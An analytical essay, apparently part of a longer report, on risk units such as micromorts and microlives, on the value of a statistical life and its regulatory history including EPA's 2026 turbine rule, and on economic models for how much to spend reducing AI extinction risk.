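According to the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2015), Howard called the switch from pricing a life to pricing a micromort cosmetic. The post defends the switch anyway, because £1.60 for a micromort is less horrible to discuss than £1.6 million for a life. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, likewise recommended the micromort to students as a "friendly" way to compare small lethal risks. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* used it to consider why a daily bicycle commute caused no stress, although it was more dangerous than flying.

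Regulators had less to gain from these units. The Dutch limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year, is already one micromort a year, and renaming it would not help them decide where to set it or what to do about accidents that kill many people at once. The microlife is even less suited to a limit, since it describes the effect of a habit averaged over a lifetime, and Spiegelhalter meant it for "popular rather than scientific consumption".

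Howard also objected on ethical grounds that people should put a price only on risks to themselves, and he hoped nobody would use his method for public policy. A county health commissioner in his audience replied that officials could not always avoid putting a price on risks to other people. The commissioner had to ask taxpayers to pay for keeping an industrial solvent out of their wells, and somebody had to decide how much that was worth.

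### Experiments on small risks and comparisons

Many people need help with small probabilities. *An effective COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy intervention focused on the relative risks* found that some people think 0.0002 is larger than 0.02, a mistake that using whole numbers avoids. It also found that people regarded a 1% or 2% risk of death as small.

Keage and Loetscher asked 284 people online to rate the risk of each activity on their list by marking a line that ran from "very low risk of death" to "very high risk of death". People tended to rate the deadlier activities as riskier, but they badly misjudged the ratios. On average they put climbing Everest at about nine times the risk of walking 27 miles, when the true ratio is 12,000. Part of that error came from the line, which was 800 pixels long and so could hardly show a ratio above 800. Some people may also have misunderstood the activities,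 since 98% said they had walked 27 miles, perhaps counting several walks together. The experiment shows a need for a unit like the micromort, but it doesn't show that the micromort meets that need, because participants never saw the figures in micromorts.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 5,520 people in Britain about ways of telling someone their chance of dying if they caught the disease. Comparisons with the odds of other dangers were less helpful than descriptions of example people, with their ages and illnesses, who faced higher or lower risks from the same disease. The differences between formats were generally small, but the study, which Spiegelhalter worked on, is some of the best evidence against tables like the one above. However, in a public consultation about deliberately infecting volunteers with the virus,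 *Exploring the acceptability of controlled human infection with SARSCoV2*, people asked for comparisons with other dangers, such as the risk of working as a tree surgeon.

*Comparing comprehension and perception for alternative speed‐of‐ageing and standard hazard ratio formats* (Heard, Rakow and Spiegelhalter, 2018) tested several ways of describing the same effect, including as faster or slower ageing. For example, exercise cuts the yearly risk of death by 19%, which equates to 2.5 more years of life, or an extra hour (two microlives) each day. People understood a personal "effective age" better than a hazard ratio. But a small change in wording removed this benefit. When told that a habit makes someone a given number of years older, people thought the habit less risky and found the information harder to understand.

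Comparisons can also persuade people without informing them. In a randomised trial, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues described a hypothetical vaccine with a rare, serious side effect to 8,998 American and British adults (*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, 2022). Adding a comparison with motor-vehicle deaths raised the share willing to take the vaccine by 2.4 percentage points. Adding the words "very low risk", which contain no new facts, raised it by 3.0 points. The trial measured willingness and perceived safety, not whether people understood the risk better.

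None of these experiments gave micromorts to one group and percentages to another. The case for the unit therefore rests mostly on convenience.

### Extinction in micromorts and microlives

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years gives everyone alive 100,000 micromorts. If the yearly chance is constant, it is:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, or about 10,500 micromorts a year

This is slightly more than a tenth of the total because a person can die in the tenth year only after surviving the first nine.

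To convert the risk to microlives, one has to assume when death would come. If a person with 40 years left died halfway through the decade, they would lose 35 years, and a 10% chance of that is an average loss of 3.5 years. The average loss would be 4 years if death came at the start of the decade and 3 years if it came at the end.

| | High input | Low input |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within ten years | 10% | 0.8% |
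| Micromorts in total | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Micromorts a year | 10,500 | 800 |
| Micromorts a day | 29 | 2.2 |
| Average loss of life expectancy | 3.5 years | About 100 days |
| Microlives in total | 61,000 | 4,900 |
| Microlives a day, spread over 40 years | 4.2 | 0.3 |

These numbers give a sense of scale that the percentages lack. At the high input, AI would more than double an average American's chance of dying on any given day. The daily risk from AI would match that of riding about 200 miles on a motorbike, or 15 miles at the low input. In microlives, the high input is equivalent to smoking about eight cigarettes a day for the rest of one's life, and the low input to smoking less than one. A 0.8% chance of death, which many people would call small, is two-thirds of the risk of climbing Everest.

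The high input, 100,000 micromorts, is also almost exactly the risk at which Howard's 25-year-old would refuse any sum of money. The match is imperfect because Howard's black pill kills at once, but the input is still a hundred times the largest risk for which he trusted a fixed price per micromort.

The daily figures are the least reliable because they treat each day's risk like that of a motorbike ride, which is over when the ride ends. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, surviving today is little evidence that a person will survive the decade. In the extreme case where all of the risk in the high input falls in the tenth year, someone who had survived nine years would still face 100,000 micromorts.

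### BASE jumps and Russian roulette

PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, makes a similar comparison in its *List of p(doom) values*. The list ranks well-known people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe among more familiar dangers, including one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack. One pull with a six-chamber revolver is 167,000 micromorts. A year of weekly BASE jumps is about 22,000, using Keage and Loetscher's figure. The high input is equivalent to more than four years of weekly jumps, and the low input to about 19 jumps.

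The arithmetic is fair, but the risks in the list cover different periods. The shark attack is a yearly risk, while many of the estimates have no deadline, which PauseAI admits makes comparison difficult. Axios also confuses periods when it asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A nervous passenger would take that figure as the risk of the flight they are on, not of a future generation of aircraft.

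A BASE jumper chooses to jump, enjoys it and can stop. These things matter because size alone does not make a risk acceptable. Research ethicists use the ordinary risks of daily life to define "minimal risk" to volunteers, and *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* argues that these risks are acceptable because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the freedom to pursue a meaningful life. People may gain a lot from AI, but no individual can opt out of the risk of extinction.

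Howard thought consent so important that he proposed a legal remedy for risks imposed without it. A court would estimate the risk that one person imposed on another and multiply it by the victim's own price for a micromort. If the result was above about $10, the victim could have the activity stopped unless the person responsible made it safer or bought the victim's agreement. For the 25-year-old, $10 corresponds to about four micromorts. AI would exceed that in a few hours at the high input and in two days at the low one.

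The comparison with jumping also leaves out that everyone would die together. If 8 billion people each made 19 BASE jumps, about 65 million would die and the rest would survive. The low input gives each person almost the same number of micromorts, but it means a 0.8% chance that AI kills everybody and a 99.2% chance that it kills nobody. Neither unit includes the people who would have been born later.

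Converting a risk to micromorts can also make a guess look like a measurement. The figure for a BASE jump comes from counting jumps and deaths, while the 10,500 micromorts a year for AI come from a round number based on one researcher's opinion. Anyone who uses micromorts for AI should at least give the range, from 8,000 to 100,000 micromorts for the decade.

### Microdooms and basis points

People who work on extinction risk have made similar units for humanity as a whole. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A basis point of existential risk is 100 times as large, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction or any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The high input is 100,000 microdooms, or 1,000 basis points, and the low input is 8,000 microdooms, or 80 basis points.

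If "doom" means that everyone dies, one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of doom) gives every person alive one micromort and amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Each person's risk is the same as from any other micromort, but the name "microdoom" makes clear that the deaths would happen together. If "doom" also includes a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, microdooms can't be converted to micromorts, which measure only the risk of death.

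These units are most useful for comparing projects that might reduce the danger. A research programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99% would be worth one basis point, or 800,000 expected lives. But a programme's value depends heavily on the starting estimate. If it removes a thousandth of whatever danger exists, it is worth 100 microdooms at the high estimate and 8 at the low one, so two funders who agreed about the research could still disagree twelvefold about its value.

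### Harms short of death

Howard's *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984) extended his method to injuries by adding "microdisability" values, so that a person could weigh a small chance of lifelong disability in the same way as a small chance of death. Spiegelhalter's microlife ignores the quality of each half-hour, so he suggested a "healthy microlife" for when the data allowed it.

Neither extension captures the diffuse test harm, in which chatbot users become slightly less satisfied with life. These users are not disabled and need not die any sooner, so their loss is zero in both micromorts and microlives.

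## The value of a statistical life

The county commissioner who challenged Howard needed a price for risks to other people, and a count of micromorts could not supply one. Officials in this position usually multiply the deaths they expect to prevent by the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk

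Suppose each of a town's 100,000 residents would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The VSL is $100 ÷ (1/100,000), or $10 million. Together, the residents would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose. A micromort is worth a millionth of the VSL, or $10 in this town. Howard's $2.43 for a micromort corresponds to a VSL of $2.43 million.

The VSL, like Howard's fixed price, applies only to small risks. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and nobody can simply multiply it by a 10% chance of extinction. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) reports that the name has caused so much trouble that the economist Trudy Ann Cameron proposed "euthanizing" it in favour of "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks".

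### Wages and surveys

Most American estimates come from the extra pay that people get for dangerous work. Some of these payments are explicit. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, mentions elephant handlers at Philadelphia's zoo, who got an extra $1,000 a year because elephants are the animals most dangerous to keepers. Usually the premium is hidden in ordinary wages, and economists look for it with a regression, a statistical method for separating the effect of one factor from the effects of others. A typical one is:

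ln(wᵢ) = a + b·pᵢ + c·qᵢ + d·Xᵢ + eᵢ

Here w is the yearly pay of worker i, p is the number of deaths a year per 100,000 workers in that kind of job, and q is the rate of injuries that don't kill. X stands for everything else the analyst knows about the worker and the job, such as schooling, experience and region, and e is the part of pay that remains unexplained. The number that matters is b, the proportional rise in pay for each extra death per 100,000 workers. If b is 0.002 and average pay is $50,000, workers get about $100 for an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, and the VSL is:

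0.002 × $50,000 × 100,000 = $10 million

In 2015 Viscusi put the average value of a statistical life in the United States at about $9 million. At that value, a worker with the average risk of dying on the job, 1 in 25,000 a year, would earn an extra $360 a year for bearing it.

Factors the analyst leaves out of X can bias b. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and noisy, and if part of the wage premium compensates for those conditions, the VSL comes out too high. But capable people can often find work that is both safer and better paid, which makes the VSL too low if the data don't capture their ability. Risk figures are usually averages for an industry or occupation, so an analyst may assign an office worker at a mining company some of the miners' risk. Workers may also not know the true risk.

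Even a perfect regression would cover only people who chose their jobs. Those who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous work, and Viscusi reports that their VSL is far below $9 million, while workers in safer jobs have a VSL of $20 million or more. It isn't obvious which figure to use for someone who didn't choose the risk, such as a child living beside a refinery.

Surveys can cover children, pensioners and illnesses that nobody gets at work. Interviewers ask people what they would pay for something like a safer car or cleaner air. Britain relies on surveys because wage studies there have given unstable results. But the people answering don't actually have to pay, and their answers often change little with the size of the risk. If someone offers $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, their VSL is $5 million based on the first answer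 and $500,000 based on the second.

Journals may also prefer studies with plausible results, and researchers may not submit studies with implausible ones. Viscusi found that this bias existed, but that correcting for it gave values close to those American agencies were using.

*Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pools more than 4,000 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 277 studies in 49 countries. The estimates come from wage studies, surveys and other evidence. Based on estimates since 2009, the average VSL is about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in high-income and OECD countries.

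### From bomber crews to chemical labels

In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a new research institute, to design a first nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, and recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them as decoys for the Soviets to shoot down. As Banzhaf recounts, the analysts had given the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify their value. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

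Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, suggested inferring the value of a pilot's life from the air force's own choices. If a replacement pilot cost $10,000 to train, but commanders would sacrifice $15,000 of equipment to save a pilot, they evidently valued him at more than the cost of training his replacement. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, made such calculations in his doctoral dissertation. The air force's instructions on when to eject from a failing aircraft implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, which cost an estimated $80 million to design and might save one to three lives a year, implied a minimum value per life of between $1.17 million and $9 million.

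Besides the commanders' valuations, Carlson noticed that pilots accepted about $2,280 in extra pay for an extra yearly risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000. He could have divided the pay by the risk to get $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but he didn't, apparently because an individual pilot was trading money for risk, not for lives.

His supervisor, Thomas Schelling, made that connection in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling asked what reducing the probability of death was worth, and to whom. His answer to the second question was "to the people who may die". At the time, courts and some economists valued a life by the earnings lost when the person died. By that method, the life of a pensioner or a stay-at-home parent is worth nothing. Schelling's method counts what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

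American regulators took about another fifteen years to follow him. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed that employers label hazardous chemicals and warn workers about them. OSHA regarded lives as too sacred to price, so it counted only lost earnings and medical bills, which it called the "cost of death". By that measure the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. OSHA appealed to Vice President George Bush, and the government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He replaced the cost of death with a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times as much. The benefits now exceeded the costs even on the budget office's other assumptions, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

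Refusing to put a price on life had nearly left the workers without protection, and other agencies soon adopted the VSL. Viscusi would like to think that the economics persuaded them, but he admits that a tenfold increase in the benefits of their rules "no doubt had substantial political appeal".

Companies have been warier of putting a value on lives. According to Viscusi, American carmakers once valued deaths at the level of court awards in their safety analyses, and juries punished them with enormous damages. He thinks this helps explain why General Motors never weighed the benefits of recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, a defect the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. A recall would have cost about $100 million, while the deaths, valued at $9.2 million each, came to $1.14 billion.

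### Official values and the price of radiation

The US Department of Transportation set its first value of a statistical life, $2.5 million, in 1993 (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). Its current figure is $14.2 million in 2025 terms (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the whole increase since then comes from adjusting the same estimate for prices and incomes.

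The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long recommended valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million after adjusting for inflation alone. Britain's equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality, is much lower, at a little over £2 million. Under the ALARP duty, an operator may have to spend several times that figure per death prevented.

| | Value of a statistical life | Value of one micromort |
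|---|---|---|
| US transport department | $14.2 million | $14.20 |
| EPA, adjusted for inflation | About $12 million | About $12 |
| British government | A little over £2 million | A little over £2 |

The gap between the two countries is partly due to income, but probably more to method, because the American transport figure is based on wages and the British one on surveys.

American nuclear regulators use the VSL to price radiation. They count dose in person-rem, where one person-rem might be one person receiving one rem, or 1,000 people receiving a thousandth of a rem each. The NRC's trial safety goals of 1983 set the sum worth spending at $1,000 per person-rem. In 1995 the NRC began deriving it from the VSL, and its 2022 revision took a VSL of $9 million and a 5.8 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem:

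$9,000,000 × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200 per person-rem

Suppose a better filter would prevent a release that happens once in 100,000 years and exposes the public to a total of 10 million person-rem. The filter avoids 100 person-rem a year on average, so it is worth up to $520,000 a year. With the transport department's VSL, the price would be about $8,200 per person-rem and the filter would be worth up to $820,000 a year. A study of miners' wages can therefore affect how much a reactor's owner spends on filters. The price also depends on the disputed assumption that even tiny doses do some harm, since avoiding harmless doses would be worth nothing at any VSL.

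### Income, age and consent

The best-known objection is that rich people have a higher VSL than poor people. This follows from the theory. If u(w) is how good it is to be alive with wealth w, u′(w) is the benefit of one more dollar, and money is worthless after death, then for a small risk:

VSL ≈ u(w) ÷ u′(w)

VSL rises with income because a richer person has a more comfortable life to lose and misses a dollar less. Viscusi's range for American workers implies that someone with twice the income has a VSL between 40% and somewhat more than 100% higher. A highway agency that used each driver's own VSL would therefore favor rich suburbs when deciding where to put crash barriers.

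Agencies avoid that by using one average for the whole country. But bus passengers on low wages may then have to pay, through their fares, $14 to avoid a micromort when they would rather have kept the money. The OECD advises governments to use national values, scaled by income per head, though it allows a shared value in cases such as the European Union. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the British health economics institute OHE, warns that this scaling gives a death in a poor country a smaller monetary value. Economists can reply that a poor country using the American figure would spend money on crash barriers that its people need for clinics. That seems right when the same people pay and benefit, but it is a weak excuse for a foreign company that takes the profits and leaves local people with the danger.

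Age has caused more political trouble than income. In 2003, EPA tried valuing people over 65 at 37% less in an analysis of a clean-air plan, but public outcry over the "senior discount" made it back down. Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, still thinks a single value is wrong. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, published in The Regulatory Review, she argues that society will pay more to let an 8-year-old live to 81 than to let an 80-year-old reach the same age.

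Counting years of life instead of whole lives makes a large difference. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) gives Viscusi's new estimate of $600,000 to $800,000 for a year of life. At $700,000, one more year for the 80-year-old is worth a twentieth of the transport department's VSL. OHE cites a study that valued the deaths caused by London's summer heat at £987 million when counting whole lives and £453 million when counting years.

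Viscusi doubts that older people value safety much less. He noticed that his son drove a Jeep without a roof while he himself chose a car with every safety device, and wage data show a higher VSL at 65 than at 18. Raising the VSL for young people has not worked either. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled it for people under 18, to $26 million, but withdrew the change in February 2026. The commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from a few surveys and that a person's VSL would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also worried about seeming to inflate the benefits of its rules. Using one VSL for all ages is hard to justify by what people would pay, but it prevents agencies from adjusting the value by age to get the answer they want.

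The objection about consent is more fundamental. Extra pay shows how much money a miner will accept for a risk the miner chose. Officials apply the same figure to a family downwind of a power station, who did not choose their risk and receive nothing for it. If a factory earned its owners $20 million and killed one neighbour on average, its benefits would exceed its costs at $14.2 million a life, even if the owners paid the neighbours nothing.

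Defenders answer that regulators mostly use the VSL to decide how much protection to demand, and that omitting it doesn't make the neighbours better off. A government that rejects a $5 million level crossing expected to save one life has implicitly valued that life at less than $5 million. The OECD prefers to state such values openly, because hidden ones vary widely between decisions. This is a good argument for using a VSL to protect people, but it doesn't justify endangering them. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1978 that no sum would be enough if we knew which neighbour would die, and he did not see why ignorance of the name should change that.

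### EPA stops counting

On 12 January 2026, EPA issued a rule on air pollution from new gas turbines without putting a dollar value on its health effects. An analysis of the 2024 proposal had valued the long-term benefits of less ozone and fewer fine particles (soot and other specks small enough to enter the lungs) at up to $670 million, according to *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026). The final analysis did put a dollar value on costs to industry, estimating that the rule would save $34 million to $87 million over eight years at the lower of its discount rates.

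EPA (2026) explained that its old figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often published single estimates instead of ranges. It had multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, although a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. And as the air got cleaner, more of the claimed benefits came from reducing pollution that was already below the legal standard, where EPA considers the effects less certain. EPA said it would keep estimating emissions but would put no money value on benefits from the two pollutants until it had enough confidence in its models.

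Almost all of this concerns how many people the pollution kills. The value of each death is only one item in a list of uncertainties. Viscusi nevertheless saw a threat to the whole system. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that valuing the expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented", and that these air rules supplied a dominant share of the mortality benefits of EPA's recent regulations. An EPA spokeswoman replied that not putting a monetary value on a health effect was not the same as ignoring it.

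*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) responds to each of EPA's reasons. Hubbell and Krupnick say that the agency had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, and that several panels of outside scientists had approved its methods. They also argue that the legal standard is a policy choice and that most experts see no safe level of fine particles. Hubbell led the team that built EPA's software for these estimates, so he is defending his own work, but one of their points is easy to verify. EPA's cost estimates are also uncertain, yet its analysis addresses that uncertainty in one short passage and still reports the estimates.

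Dudley is a more convincing critic because she agrees with much of EPA's complaint. Reductions in fine particles account for half the measured benefits of all federal regulation, which she finds hard to believe, and she thinks the agency's cautious assumptions exaggerated them. She wants more likely estimates, with ranges that show the uncertainty, but she rejects leaving the benefits out. That seems the right answer to uncertainty. If a benefit could be $500 million or $1 billion, officials who leave it blank are in effect counting it as zero when they add up the dollars, even though they know it isn't. RAND's analysts made the same mistake with the bomber crews. One of them, Edward Barlow, later warned that factors nobody could yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration".

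The blank in the turbine rule probably left out little, because EPA expected the rule to change emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by no more than about 300 tons a year compared with the old standards. The precedent matters more. Presidents since Reagan have ordered agencies to weigh costs against benefits, but Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR in a report carried by GBH that no enforceable law makes the agency do so in any particular way. Forty years of practice rested on orders, guidelines and habit, so EPA could abandon it for its two most important pollutants in a few pages of the turbine analysis, without refuting the VSL. The transport department still uses the VSL, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission went back to the standard version the following month.

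EPA says it will resume monetising when its updated models meet "rigorous" standards (Axios, 2026, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*). Courts have since stopped the agency from abandoning a strict 2024 limit on soot. An appeals court refused its request in June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*), and another ruling in July gave it until early 2027 to put the limit into effect. Those cases were about the limit itself and left EPA free to choose how it does its calculations.

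Others have continued to make these estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost of the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. A month later, Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* described an analysis that corrected EPA's case for dropping the vehicle standards and found a net loss of $670 billion instead of a net benefit.

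## Pricing AI extinction risk with the value of a statistical life

Air pollution suits the VSL because it adds a little to each person's risk and leaves most people alive to pay for cleaner air. Extinction is a large risk that everyone shares. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the VSL anyway to work out what Americans should pay to make extinction by AI less likely. (The diffuse loss of life satisfaction kills nobody, so the VSL prices it at zero.)

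### More than a year's income for a 1% risk

American agencies value a life at $10 million or more. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth at least $100,000 to each person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to avoid that risk. The sum is large, but it protects about 40 years of remaining life. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time at 5% to 10% of GDP a year.

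Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while people avoided a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He does not argue that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also inexact because people who stayed at home were mostly protecting themselves and their families, and staying at home would not protect anyone from extinction.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. What to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

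### The model

Jones's model covers a single period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180. If η is 0.01, which is a low guess, and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

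Effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more, so the full model needs a curve that links money to risk. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is impossible to remove at any price, and each year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk that is left:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ʸ

where y is total spending in years of GDP. A whole year's GDP would therefore cut the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones pointed out in slides from August 2025. The model still recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

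### A problem with the units

That recommendation would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth at the VSL it starts from. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year would give up 15.8% of that for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years' income as one unit, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so safety looks ten times cheaper than it is. The mismatch is easiest to see in Jones's test for when to spend nothing:

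ξ × T × WTP < 1

In this test, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove (0.5), T is the number of years (10), and WTP is willingness to pay, the most that people would give to remove all of the removable risk (0.6 years' GDP after discounting). Their product is 3, so Jones concludes that spending is worthwhile. But spending a year's GDP would remove only half of that risk, a benefit worth 0.3 years' GDP, and spreading the payment over ten years does not improve the return. Without the T, the test gives 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero.

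The table shows the best yearly spending as a share of GDP, first from Jones's equation and then with the units matched. The rows for the report's two inputs use the same equation with risks of 0.8% and 10%.

| Case | Jones's equation | Units matched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
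| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Low input, 0.8% | About 13% | 0 |
| High input, 10% | About 40% | About 16% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the risk and 0% to 100% for the share of it that spending could remove. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or money hardly reduced it. Matching the units would reduce spending to zero in most of the other runs as well.

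### Inputs that nobody has measured

Of the inputs that matter most, only the value of life is supported by much evidence, and even that was disputed. Gans, an economist who attended a conference where Jones presented the paper, reports that another economist, Judy Chevalier, inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on asteroid defence. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $7,500 per person. But a value inferred from current spending can hardly be used to show that current spending is too low.

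The 1% risk is a cautious choice, since the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining whether it would have any reason to.

The removable share and the effect of a year's GDP are guesses. No one has spent even a thousandth of a year's GDP on AI safety, so there are no results to fit a curve to. The simulations cannot fix this, because drawing the effect of a year's GDP evenly between 0% and 99% is itself an assumption, one that gives the effect only about a one in ten chance of being below 10%.

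A simpler calculation doesn't need the curve. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he could not name the right amount, but his modelling suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year, or about $940 per American. At $10 million a life, this is worth paying if each year's spending lowers everyone's risk by about 1 in 10,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the spending would lower risk by about a third as much, but the first projects that researchers fund might do much better than the curve. Someone who expects them to can still defend spending $310 billion, but not the 15.8%.

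### Growth against extinction

Money may also be the wrong thing to count. Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI down dramatically, in which case people mainly give up the benefits of AI rather than money. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) had already modelled the choice between those benefits and the danger.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society can switch the AI off at any time. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk (10% ÷ 1%). Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they consume in a year. That multiple rises as they get richer, at a speed that depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

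| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is never to switch the AI on.

The results differ so much because wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer if γ is 1, but has a ceiling if γ is 2. The average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 7.1%. With a γ of 3, the maximum is 2.6%.

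Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, doubling lifespans, the acceptable risk would rise to 25–30% for a γ of 2 or 3. In the model, a death from AI counts the same as a death from cancer, so fewer deaths from one can make up for a higher chance of the other. By these figures, the high input of 10% exceeds the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth but not if it also doubles lifespans, and the low input is acceptable in both cases.

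Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows for growth of 2% a year without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. In one of his examples, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. He also finds that a six-month pause for safety research can help or hurt, depending on γ, the discount rate and how much safer the pause makes AI.

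### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case. They ask whether a particular package of precautions would pass the test that American agencies already apply to road safety.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade at about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They assume that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

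Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefit to them.

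Most of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the package. With a more typical value of life and discount rate, and a reduction of 0.5 points instead of 0.1, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The size of the reduction is a judgement, though, and under the unfavourable assumptions the package's costs would exceed its benefits if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

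The argument is also less about AI than it seems, because most of the money would go on defences against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On their least favourable assumptions, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a much easier test than Jones's, because a government can approve a cheap project without knowing the best amount to spend in total.

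### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis normally lets officials judge each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why this fails for very large projects. In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each would halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent either one alone. It would give up 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because people who have already given up 40% feel further losses more keenly.

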